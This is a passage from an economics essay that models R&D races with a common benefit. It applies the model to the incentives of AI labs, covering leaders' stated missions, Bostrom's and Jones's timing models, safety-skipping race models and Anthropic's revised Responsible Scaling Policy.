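The winner gets the private prize Π, and the loser gets nothing. A profit-seeking firm 1 facing a rival with speed h₂ therefore expects

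(h₁Π − c(h₁)) / (r + h₁ + h₂).

The numerator is the firm's expected gain from a year of racing, which is its chance h₁ of winning times the prize, minus the year's costs. Dividing by r + h₁ + h₂ converts this yearly amount into a present value, because the firm discounts future gains at the rate r and the race has a chance of h₁ + h₂ of ending each year with a winner.

### Adding a benefit that comes whoever wins

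Now suppose firm 1 also values the discovery itself. A drug company might care about the patients who will be cured, whichever company's name is on the box. Let B be the common benefit, the part of the payoff that firm 1 gets whoever wins. The extension of the race to include B, and all the numbers that follow from it, are own calculations and not results of Lee and Wilde. Firm 1's payoff becomes

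V₁ = [h₁Π + (h₁ + h₂)B − c(h₁)] / (r + h₁ + h₂).

A little more speed adds Π + B − c′(h₁) to the top line, where c′ is the yearly cost of one more unit of speed. It also adds one to the bottom line, which costs the firm V₁, because a faster race gives up the rest of the race sooner. The firm should speed up until the gain equals the loss:

Π + B − c′(h₁) = V₁.

Substituting the formula for V₁ and rearranging gives

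c′(h₁)(r + h₁ + h₂) − c(h₁) = (r + h₂)Π + rB.

The left side rises with h₁, so anything that increases the right side makes firm 1 go faster. B appears on the right only in the term rB, because firm 1 will eventually get B even if it does very little, as long as its rival keeps working. Its own effort only brings the date forward, so a perfectly patient firm, with r = 0, would ignore B. The private prize Π has a weight of r + h₂, because firm 1 loses Π for good if its rival gets there first, and a faster rival makes that more likely.

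With r = 0.05 and h₂ = 0.5, the weight on Π is 0.55 and the weight on B is 0.05, so a unit of private prize counts 11 times as much as a unit of common benefit. If the rival's speed, h₂, were 1, it would count 21 times as much. With no rival, the two would count equally, because neither would arrive without firm 1's work.

Suppose the prize is 1 and the flow cost of speed h is 0.6875 × h², chosen so that two profit-seeking firms both settle at a speed of 0.5. If the rival stays at 0.5, giving firm 1 a common benefit equal to the prize raises its best speed only to 0.534. Doubling the prize instead would raise it to 0.829.

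The concern weight from the earlier sections has an even smaller effect. Suppose the winner gets a permanent monopoly in the linear market, earning 1/4 a year while buyers gain 1/8. If firm 1 has a weight of 1/3, it values the buyers' gain at a sixth of the monopoly profit. As a common benefit, this adds only about 1.5% to the right side of the equation. Firm 1 would also charge less than its rival if it won, which makes winning worth slightly more to it. With both effects included, its speed rises only from 0.5 to about 0.52, whereas the same weight raised its output in the Cournot duopoly by half.

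If firm 1 instead thinks the technology will do harm worth 1 whoever wins, B is −1, and its best speed falls only from 0.5 to 0.465. A firm that thinks an invention is harmful may therefore race for it almost as hard as one that expects no harm or benefit beyond the prize.

Patient firms can still care about delay. Many benefits recur, as when a vaccine prevents a certain number of deaths each year. If the yearly benefit b is permanent, its present value B is b/r, so rB equals b. A lower discount rate r reduces the weight on B but raises B in the same proportion. The firm therefore responds to b, the value of one more year with the discovery. When b is large enough, the common benefit can matter more than the prize. The next section considers whether some AI labs believe they are in that position.

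### Speeding up or leaving it to the rival

How firm 1 responds when its rival speeds up follows from the same equation. A rise in h₂ adds Π to the right side, and c′(h₁) to the left, so firm 1 speeds up only if Π exceeds c′(h₁). This is the same as

h₁Π > c(h₁) + rB.

For a profit-seeker, B is zero, so the condition only requires that the firm's expected winnings in a year exceed its running costs. No profit-seeker would race unless this held. As Lee and Wilde showed, profit-seekers therefore always respond to a faster rival by going faster themselves, which makes their speeds strategic complements.

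For a concerned firm, the condition holds exactly when V₁ is larger than B, the payoff firm 1 would get if its rival won at once. A firm that would lose from its rival's immediate success therefore speeds up when the rival does, while one that would gain slows down because the rival is doing more of the work.

The table gives firm 1's best speed for several combinations of prize and benefit.

| Rival's speed | Π = 1, B = 0 | Π = 1, B = 1 | Π = 1, B = 20 | Π = 0, B = 10 |
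|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.224 | 0.335 | 1.187 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 1.049 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.594 | 0.971 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.889 | 0.170 |

With these costs, firm 1 matches its rival's acceleration when B is below about 7.3 times the prize and eases off when B is higher. The firm with a B of 20 eases off only slightly and stays faster than a profit-seeker throughout, because it still wants the prize and still loses a lot by waiting.

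A socially concerned firm leaves much of the work to its rival when the private prize is small. The last column could describe a charity that is looking for a cure and has no use for the patent. If a rival with a speed of 0.5 joins, the charity slows from 0.804 to 0.465, so about two thirds of the rival's effort replaces the charity's own. This is not necessarily a bad decision, because the charity can use the money it saves elsewhere.

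Two such charities would each settle at a speed of 0.476, although they would do best together if each ran at 0.828. Each ignores that its own success would also give the other what it wants. Because of this free riding, a group of sincere firms can be too slow even though each of them badly wants the discovery.

### Does concern pay in a race?

In this race, a profit-seeking rival speeds up in response to a concerned firm, whereas in the Cournot duopoly it would cut its output. Suppose firm 1 values a common benefit B equal to the prize and firm 2 wants only the prize. If firm 2 kept its speed at 0.5, firm 1's expected profit, excluding B, would fall from 0.3125 to 0.3118. But firm 2 speeds up to 0.507, firm 1 chooses 0.535, and firm 1's profit falls to 0.3096. The rival's reaction makes the loss about four times as large, much as it did when the cafés competed on price.

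Much depends on when the firms pay for their research. In Loury's version they pay for all of it at the start, and Lee and Wilde report that he reached the opposite conclusion about competition. As the number of firms grows, each of them invests less. A firm that has paid in advance saves nothing when the race ends early, so a faster rival just lowers the return on its investment. The firm's extra speed then has a value of

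[(r + h₂)Π + rB] / (r + h₁ + h₂)².

The prize still outweighs the common benefit by the same ratio, eleven to one in the example. But firm 1 now speeds up in response to its rival only if (h₁ − h₂ − r)Π exceeds 2rB, so it must already be well ahead in speed. Two equal firms therefore always treat their speeds as strategic substitutes, each slowing down when the other speeds up. In that race, a slightly concerned firm can make its rival slow down and profit as a result.

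Research has both upfront and ongoing costs. A laboratory that takes years to build is mostly paid for before the race is decided, while a firm can stop paying salaries and cloud computing bills soon after it loses. A socially concerned firm is therefore more likely to slow its rivals down where research consists mainly of large early investments, and to speed them up where it consists mainly of spending that can be stopped quickly.

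### A public firm in the race

Economists have studied the race with a state-owned firm that maximises total welfare. In the terms used above, this firm has a B but no Π, because it values its rival's prize as much as its own. It also takes its rival's research costs into account.

Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, find that replacing one of two private firms with a public one makes both firms invest less. The innovation arrives later on average, but welfare is higher because the firms duplicate less work. The numerical race gives the same pattern if the prize is everything society gains from the innovation. The public firm's speed is 0.212 and its private rival's is 0.409, compared with 0.5 each when both are private. The average wait rises from 1 year to 1.6 years, and welfare rises from 0.625 to 0.708 (own calculation). The private firm slows down too because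 speeds are complements.

*Public regulation of R&D racings* (Bontems and Vercammen, 2006), a preliminary conference draft about agricultural biotechnology, reports that *R&D competition between public and private sectors* (Ishibashi and Matsumura, 2006) also studied a race without outside benefits. It reports that in this line of work the public firm raises welfare by slowing the race. The draft then adds two reasons why society may gain more than the winner does. The discovery can lead to further inventions that the winner can't charge for, and a private winner charges farmers a monopoly price. When society's extra gain is large, the public firm invests aggressively instead.

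In their model, each firm chooses its probability of success in a single contest, and a coin toss decides the winner if both succeed. If a profit-seeker without a rival would choose 50%, two competing profit-seekers each choose 40%. If a public firm replaces one of them and the discovery is worth no more to society than the prize, the public firm chooses 29% and the private firm 43%. If the discovery is worth twice the prize to society, whoever wins, the public firm chooses 67% and the private firm 33% (own calculation from their formulas). In both cases the private firm's choice moves in the opposite direction from the public firm's, because efforts are substitutes in a single contest without running costs.

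A concerned firm with a large B resembles the public firm in the second case, but one with an ordinary concern weight is closer to a profit-seeker because it still wants Π for itself.

### Where the race equation stops

In the equation, the winner takes the only prize and the loser gets nothing. Bontems and Vercammen call that assumption extreme, because later research builds on what the losers learned. If second place is worth something, the private prize is the difference in value between first and second place. That difference may be much smaller than the value of winning, which would give the common benefit more influence.

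In the model, no firm is ever ahead. A firm that has worked for five years has the same chance of success tomorrow as one that started this morning, as long as both spend at the same rate. In many real races, firms can see who is closer, so a laggard may give up and a leader with a safe margin may relax. The model cannot describe either response.

Both firms also know Π, B and each other's speed. When the rival is fast, misjudging B barely affects a firm's plans, because B has so little weight. But a mistake about the rival's speed directly changes the weight the firm puts on the prize. If the firms overestimate each other's speed, both will run too fast, and neither will learn of the error until the race is over.

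Finally, the size of B doesn't depend on how fast the firms go. This is a reasonable assumption for a better battery but a poor one for a technology that a hurried team might release before it is safe. In that case, the common benefit would shrink as the race sped up, so a firm that cared about it would have a reason to slow down, which the equation omits.

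## Belief in large benefits as a reason for AI labs to go faster

In the race equation, a common benefit makes a firm hurry only if the firm loses something when that benefit is delayed. The heads of several AI labs expect their technology's benefits to be far larger than anything their companies could earn, so for them that loss might be large. The argument for speed is then that advanced AI will bring very large benefits, each year of delay loses some of them, and a lab can bring them sooner by working faster, so it should improve its systems' capabilities as fast as it can.

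### What the labs' leaders say

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expects an end to most cancer, cures for most mental illness and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan, though he says many details will almost certainly prove wrong. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Google DeepMind's aim "to ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity".

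In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), attributes "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in universal prosperity. This sounds like a firm with a positive concern weight, which builds more than profit alone would justify, but it could also describe a firm that expects its revenue to grow.

OpenAI's Charter requires the company to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", but for a different reason. OpenAI argues that it can't influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society through policy and safety advocacy alone. This argument supports staying near the frontier, but it doesn't require the frontier to advance faster.

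The same people also argue for caution. The Charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve safety problems before going further. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when needed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), wants government to have the power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. People who think a great deal is at stake have reasons both to hurry and to be careful, and which is stronger depends on how much would be lost in a year of delay.

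### The price of a year's delay

In the race equation, firm 1's incentive to go faster is

(r + h₂)Π + rB.

Suppose the private prize Π is 1, the rival's speed h₂ is 0.5 and the lab values the common benefit B at 15. If the lab discounts the future at 5% a year, B raises its incentive from 0.55 to 1.30 and its best speed from 0.50 to 0.93. If it discounts at 0.5%, B raises the incentive only from 0.505 to 0.58 and the best speed from 0.49 to 0.54 (own calculation).

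Both labs believe the benefits are equally large, but the second barely hurries because a benefit of 15 that arrives a year late is still worth 14.93 to it, compared with 14.27 to the first. To justify speed, a lab therefore has to show both that AI's benefits are enormous and that each year of delay loses a lot of their value.

That is easier when the benefit recurs every year, like the deaths a vaccine prevents, because patience hardly matters in that case. With a permanent benefit of 0.75 a year, the more patient lab has an incentive of about 1.26, nearly as high as the less patient lab's (own calculation).

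A B of 15 also requires an unusual amount of concern. A firm with a concern weight of 1/3 that valued only its buyers' gains had a common benefit of one sixth of its prize, and 15 is ninety times that (own calculation). To reach 15, a lab has to value much more than its customers' savings. Counting cures for people who never buy from it might be enough.

So far, the benefit B has been treated as certain. If a hurried launch could destroy it, the size of B no longer affects whether a lab should wait, because B multiplies both sides of the comparison. Waiting a year reduces the value of the benefit by a share r but improves the chance of getting it. If a lab thinks that launching now has an 80% chance of going well, then at a discount rate of 5% it should wait a year if that would raise the chance above about 84%. At 0.5%, it should wait if the chance would rise above 80.4% (own calculation).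 A lab that cares a great deal about the distant future, and so has a low discount rate, should therefore be willing to wait for quite small gains in safety.

### Who loses when AI comes later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about technology in general. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. That is a reason to go faster, but he concluded that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of what could be gained, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it.

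That conclusion depends on counting people who may never be born. If only people alive today count, delay is much more expensive, because many of them will die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this second view. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has another 40 years to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

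(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The high threshold comes from the 1,400 years. If AI would extend the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33% (own calculation).

The formula compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. Under his basic assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years. If research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting gains too little and launching at once is best (own calculation from his model).

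In this model, discounting future years of life makes it best to wait longer before launch, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Impatient people care less about the centuries they might gain and more about the next few decades, which a bad launch would take from them. Discounting has the opposite effect in the race equation.

Bostrom also considers a lab or government that can choose when to develop the system and, separately, when to release it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. For many of his settings, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This only partly supports the fourth step of the argument, because it favours fast development but not fast release.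 A lab with a rival close behind might also find it hard to pause.

In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that pauses still faces danger from the systems it already has. If safety research makes no progress during the pause, the pause only adds to the total danger.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Unlike a patient choosing surgery for himself, a lab would decide for everyone, including people who would refuse the operation. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait. He also says his analysis doesn't imply particular policies, and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

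### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies the same trade-off with economic growth as the main benefit, and asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to Bostrom's summary, a planner in the paper decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

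In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and growth stops when the planner turns AI off. The 10% gain in consumption outweighs the 1% risk of death as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose it is worth six times a year's consumption to people today, so the planner leaves AI on at first. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the planner eventually turns AI off.

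If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner stops after 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times higher, but the chance that everyone dies along the way is one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4% (own calculation).

Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's paper tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because AI could then save lives as well as end them. The case for speed is therefore stronger for a lab that expects to cure diseases than for one that expects to make people rich.

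The option to pause can also change whether going faster is best. Bostrom credits Houlden with extending Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. A 2025 correction to Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* reported that a coding error had hidden cases in which some pause was best.

### How much sooner one lab can bring the benefits

Amodei gives a reason to doubt the third step. He writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable and are "fundamentally driven by powerful market forces", but that people can greatly change the risks. He gives this as one reason Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits. If he is right, a lab that works faster mostly changes when the benefits arrive.

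In the race, that change can be small. Suppose the lab with a B of 15 and a discount rate of 5% faces one profit-seeking rival. If neither cared about the common benefit, each would have a speed of 0.5. Because the lab does care, its speed rises to 0.92 and its rival's to 0.56, which shortens the average wait for the discovery from 12 months to about 8. With several rivals, the gain is smaller still. If they had a combined speed of 2 and didn't react, the lab's belief in the benefits would bring the discovery forward by only about ten days (own calculation).

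Finishing a model sooner also doesn't necessarily bring its benefits forward by the same amount of time. Amodei notes that experiments on cells and patients take time however clever the researcher is. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to overload that system unless governments reform it. If approval is the bottleneck, a model that arrives four months early may add to the backlog without curing anyone four months earlier. A lab that wanted cures might then do more good by helping to speed up approval, which Amodei calls for. He also expects AI to find ways around many such obstacles over time, which would make an earlier start worth more.

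### Wider access or greater capability

A lab that wants AI to do more good could make its current systems cheaper and more widely available, or it could build more powerful ones. The oligopoly models predict that a concerned lab would do the first, by offering lower prices, higher usage limits and more free use. They do not directly cover the second. The closest results come from the models of cost-cutting research, where a concern weight of 0.3 at both firms raised output by about a quarter but research by only 5%.

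Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric light and pumps already existed, and life in the town changed when the power lines arrived, so the comparison is an argument for access to AI. They also write that "Frontier capability is only part of the job" and that the bigger task is to turn it into tools people can use. Yet the first of their three goals is an automated AI researcher, which would speed up the development of more capable systems. They say they also need such systems to make progress on safety.

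When chips are scarce, a lab's concern for today's users can slow its work on the next model. Suppose a lab without competitors has enough chips to serve 0.7 of the buyers in the linear market, and uses for research whatever its customers don't need. If it seeks only profit, it serves 0.5 of the buyers and has 0.2 left for research. If it has a concern weight of 1/3, it serves 0.6 and has 0.1 left (own calculation). A real lab would weigh the two uses against each other, and one that expected great benefits from its next model might cut back on service.

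OpenAI's 2026 statements commit it to "abundant" and "affordable" AI, but they contain no prices, usage limits or numbers of free users by which to judge that commitment. Even good figures would be hard to interpret. A free version of a chatbot helps people who can't pay and also attracts people who may pay later. A lab may keep its strongest model from the public because the model is dangerous, or because a few large customers will pay more for it.

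### Telling a mission from a profit motive

A lab that wanted only profit would still have good reasons to say its technology benefits humanity. Felstead points out that the labs are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors, whatever they declare in public. The Decoder described Altman's principles as also justifying OpenAI's business decisions. Amodei says he avoids dwelling on AI's benefits partly because it can sound like propaganda. But warnings may also serve a company, and Quartz wrote that his later essay on AI's dangers also reads as a positioning statement.

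An outsider who doesn't know how much a lab expects to earn can't infer its motive from its speed either. The lab with a prize of 1 and a common benefit of 15 chooses a speed of 0.93 against a rival at 0.5. A lab that cared only about profit but expected a prize of 2.36 would choose the same speed (own calculation).

The labs do react differently when something changes. The table shows each lab's best speed after two changes, at a 5% discount rate (own calculation).

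| | Lab that values the common benefit (Π = 1, B = 15) | Lab that wants only profit (Π = 2.36, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's speed is 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Rival's speed doubles to 1 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Rival's speed is 0.5, private prize halves | 0.79 | 0.57 |

When its rival speeds up, a lab that values the common benefit slows down slightly, while a profit-seeking lab speeds up. This difference is clear in the model but less so in practice, because a lab that distrusts its rival might also speed up, for reasons unrelated to profit. A law or contract that made the winner share its earnings would be a better test in that respect, and it would slow the profit-seeking lab much more than the other.

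OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping. Only the first kind of lab would want to keep this promise. In the race, the lab with a B of 15 would prefer its rival to win at once, which is worth 15 to it, over continuing to race, which is worth about 14.7 (own calculation). Euronews (2026) reports that Altman's 2026 principles leave the promise out. The omission is some evidence of a weaker mission, but OpenAI may just doubt that any competitor would qualify. Altman has also argued for sharing the technology broadly, with "no one to have the ring", which is a different way of showing concern for everyone.

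Mission statements are even weaker evidence, because companies can easily rewrite them. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 the company wanted AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Ebrahim, a critic quoted in the article, notes that neither the OpenAI foundation's current mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety.

Better evidence would come from choices that cost a lab money. Duarte and colleagues tested whether Coop's stores charged more where they had less competition, and the same test could work for AI. Researchers could check whether a lab charges as much as customers will pay when no competitor can match its model, and whether free users lose access first when it runs short of chips. Giving away a valuable discovery, such as a treatment for a disease that mainly affects poor countries, would also be evidence, although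 a company might do that once for the publicity.

Such tests would measure a company's behavior, which may not match its leaders' beliefs. A chief executive who sincerely wants to cure diseases still depends on investors, so a lab may give its mission more weight when money is easy to raise.

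## Caring which lab wins

A lab that valued only the benefits of AI would be content if a rival delivered them first. But people who run labs may also want the first very powerful system to come from their own lab, either because they think their rivals are careless or because they distrust what a rival or its government would do with it. In the race equation, this preference adds to the private prize Π rather than the common benefit B, because the lab gets what it wants only by winning.

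If a lab values the world at W₁ when it wins and at W₂ when its rival wins, the common benefit B is W₂, and the private prize is W₁ − W₂ plus whatever money the winner earns. With the discount rate of 5% and rival's speed of 0.5 used earlier, the private prize has eleven times the weight of the common benefit, so a small preference about who wins can outweigh a large concern for B.

### A lab that thinks it is safer

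Suppose the money prize is 1 and powerful AI might cause a catastrophe that the lab values at −100. There are no other benefits. If the lab thinks the risk is 15% whoever wins, B is −15 and its incentive to go faster is

0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × (−15) = −0.20.

The lab stays out, because it would only bring the danger forward. Now suppose it thinks the risk would be 10% if it won and 15% if its rival did. Winning then avoids five percentage points of risk, which is worth 5, so the private prize rises from 1 to 6. The incentive becomes

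0.55 × 6 + 0.05 × (−15) = 2.55.

A lab that ignored the harm would have an incentive of 0.55. The lab that fears a catastrophe has a best speed of 1.45, almost three times the indifferent lab's 0.5 (own calculation, like the other race numbers in this section).

The lab enters the race if it thinks it is only 0.4 percentage points safer than its rival, and at 1.4 points it races as fast as a lab that ignores the harm. Above 1.4 points, a worse catastrophe makes it race faster. If the harm were 200 instead of 100, its incentive would be 4.55. Its incentive would still be 2.00 without the money prize, so it doesn't need to want money. The charity looking for a cure eased off when a rival joined, but it would have sped up if it had thought the rival's cure was dangerous.

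The lab races only because its rival does. If the rival's speed were zero, the incentive would be 0.05 × 6 − 0.75, or −0.45. The lab enters the race once the rival's speed exceeds 0.075.

### Enmity and skipped precautions

In these examples, a lab goes faster by spending more, and its speed doesn't affect the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that get ahead by skipping precautions. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

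A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The capability range μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε/n, since the team's own precautions matter only if it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

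s = μ/(en),

and if this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams and μ = 1, it is 50% at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5. With five teams and e = 0.5 it is 60%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

When enmity is zero (e = 0), every team chooses complete safety, however many teams there are. So in this model, a team that values AI's benefits no matter who delivers them has no reason to skip precautions, though the model leaves out any harm from delay. A team that fears its rival would use AI to build a tyranny has high enmity even if its motives are good.

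Armstrong and colleagues also find that the teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The table gives the risk of disaster at μ = 1, calculated here from their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
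| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When every team's capabilities are known, the leader cuts its safety just enough that the second team won't try to undercut it. If the two are close in capability, that is a large cut.

This finding probably depends on how the model picks the winner. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, points out that when teams know each other's positions, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. If luck also matters, a tiny cut raises the chance of winning only slightly. The post shows that a team should then move resources from safety to speed only if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe result, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it expects to lose if its rival wins.

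Suppose the lab in the earlier example has a 50% chance of winning, its AI would be safe with probability 90% and its rival's with probability 85%, and it would value a safe AI equally whoever built it. Under the rule, it should give up at most about half a percentage point of its own safety to raise its chance of winning to 55%. If it valued a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, it could give up about four points (own calculation). Believing it is safer therefore gives a lab a strong reason to spend more on the race but almost no reason to test less.

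The post also considers a careful team facing a reckless one. Each step towards the rival's methods raises the careful team's chance of winning, up to one half if it copies the rival completely, but removes part of its safety advantage. If these trade-offs are linear, the post's analysis, as corrected in the comments, implies that the team should stop once its chance of winning reaches one in four.

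### Enmity between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) studies two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker, safer one. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

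Most of the factors they study can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on the circumstances, but enmity, when it has any effect, always raises it. In their example, Russia might cut corners to beat an American weapons project, but Britain probably wouldn't.

Enmity also affects whether a close race is dangerous. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning by cutting corners, it does so, and catching up lowers the risk. When enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and catching up raises the risk. A lab that narrows the gap with the leader can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

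Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Reducing the risk per attempt from 18% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. They find that further improvements always help once the technology is safe enough, but that it has to be safer to reach that point when enmity is lower. Labs probably feel less enmity towards one another than hostile states do, so a lab that shares its safety research with rivals has some reason to worry that sharing will backfire.

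### When a shared catastrophe drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why a large enough catastrophe wouldn't frighten everyone into waiting. Two players are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to do so pays a cost I, and with probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V. The other player gets a share S of the prize. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. The first player's payoff is

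(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the second player's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it drops out of the comparison. A player would therefore rather go first if V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large the catastrophe.

Suppose π is 85%, D is 100, I is 0.5 and the winner takes everything. Each player would rather go first if the prize is worth more than 0.59, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 18.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper limit rises to 35.9 and the lower one doesn't change (own calculation from Tan's formulas), so a worse catastrophe widens the region but does not deter either player.

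This result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same level of risk. Waiting then neither postpones nor reduces the danger. But in the race equation, the shared harm has a weight of r, because a lab that holds back delays it. That weight is small compared with r + h₂ when the rival is fast, so Tan's result is nearly right for a tight race but misleading when the rival is years behind. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, in which players choose whether to start racing at all. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the harm from the shared catastrophe would exceed the gain from going first.

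If a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, the catastrophe term no longer cancels out. Going first is worth an extra D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D = 100 and safety levels of 90% and 85%, the premium is 5, the same amount the safer lab added to its prize in the race. The players who worry most about catastrophe and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest incentive to go first. Tan argues that the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified moving fast in this way.

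One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With these numbers, and equal beliefs about safety, the second player would need about 49% of it to close the suicide region. But sharing the money would not remove the saviour premium. With an equal split, a player who thought its system was five points safer would still rather deploy first (own calculation).

### The case for a safety-minded lab at the frontier

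Anthropic publicly defends building the most advanced AI systems with several claims. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that AI could start to transform the world within about a decade and that the evidence for this justifies serious preparation. Its chief executive, as the previous section described, thinks market forces make AI's basic development inevitable. If both are right, a careful lab that doesn't build these systems won't prevent the technology and will have less influence over how it arrives.

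Being at the frontier is also supposed to improve a lab's safety research. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, says the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". Researchers who can study only older systems may miss problems that appear in more capable ones.

A leading lab can also set an example. In explaining version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that governments, including California's and New York's, later began requiring companies to publish such frameworks. This is some evidence that an example can spread, although other labs may already have been planning the same thing. None of the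 models so far includes this effect. If a lab did raise its rivals' standards, a rival's win would be less dangerous, so W₂ would be higher and the lab would have less reason to insist on winning itself.

### What changed in the policy on pausing

Anthropic's original policy required stricter protections once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. If the company couldn't keep up with the required safety procedures, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

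Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In the new text, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", since overall risk depends on what several developers do. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

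Anthropic also gives practical reasons in the announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against model theft "currently not possible". The company now separates what it will do regardless of other companies' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

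The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change to the policy, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. A critic commenting on that post objects that the policy was clearly presented as unconditional, and that making it depend on rivals is a massive change.

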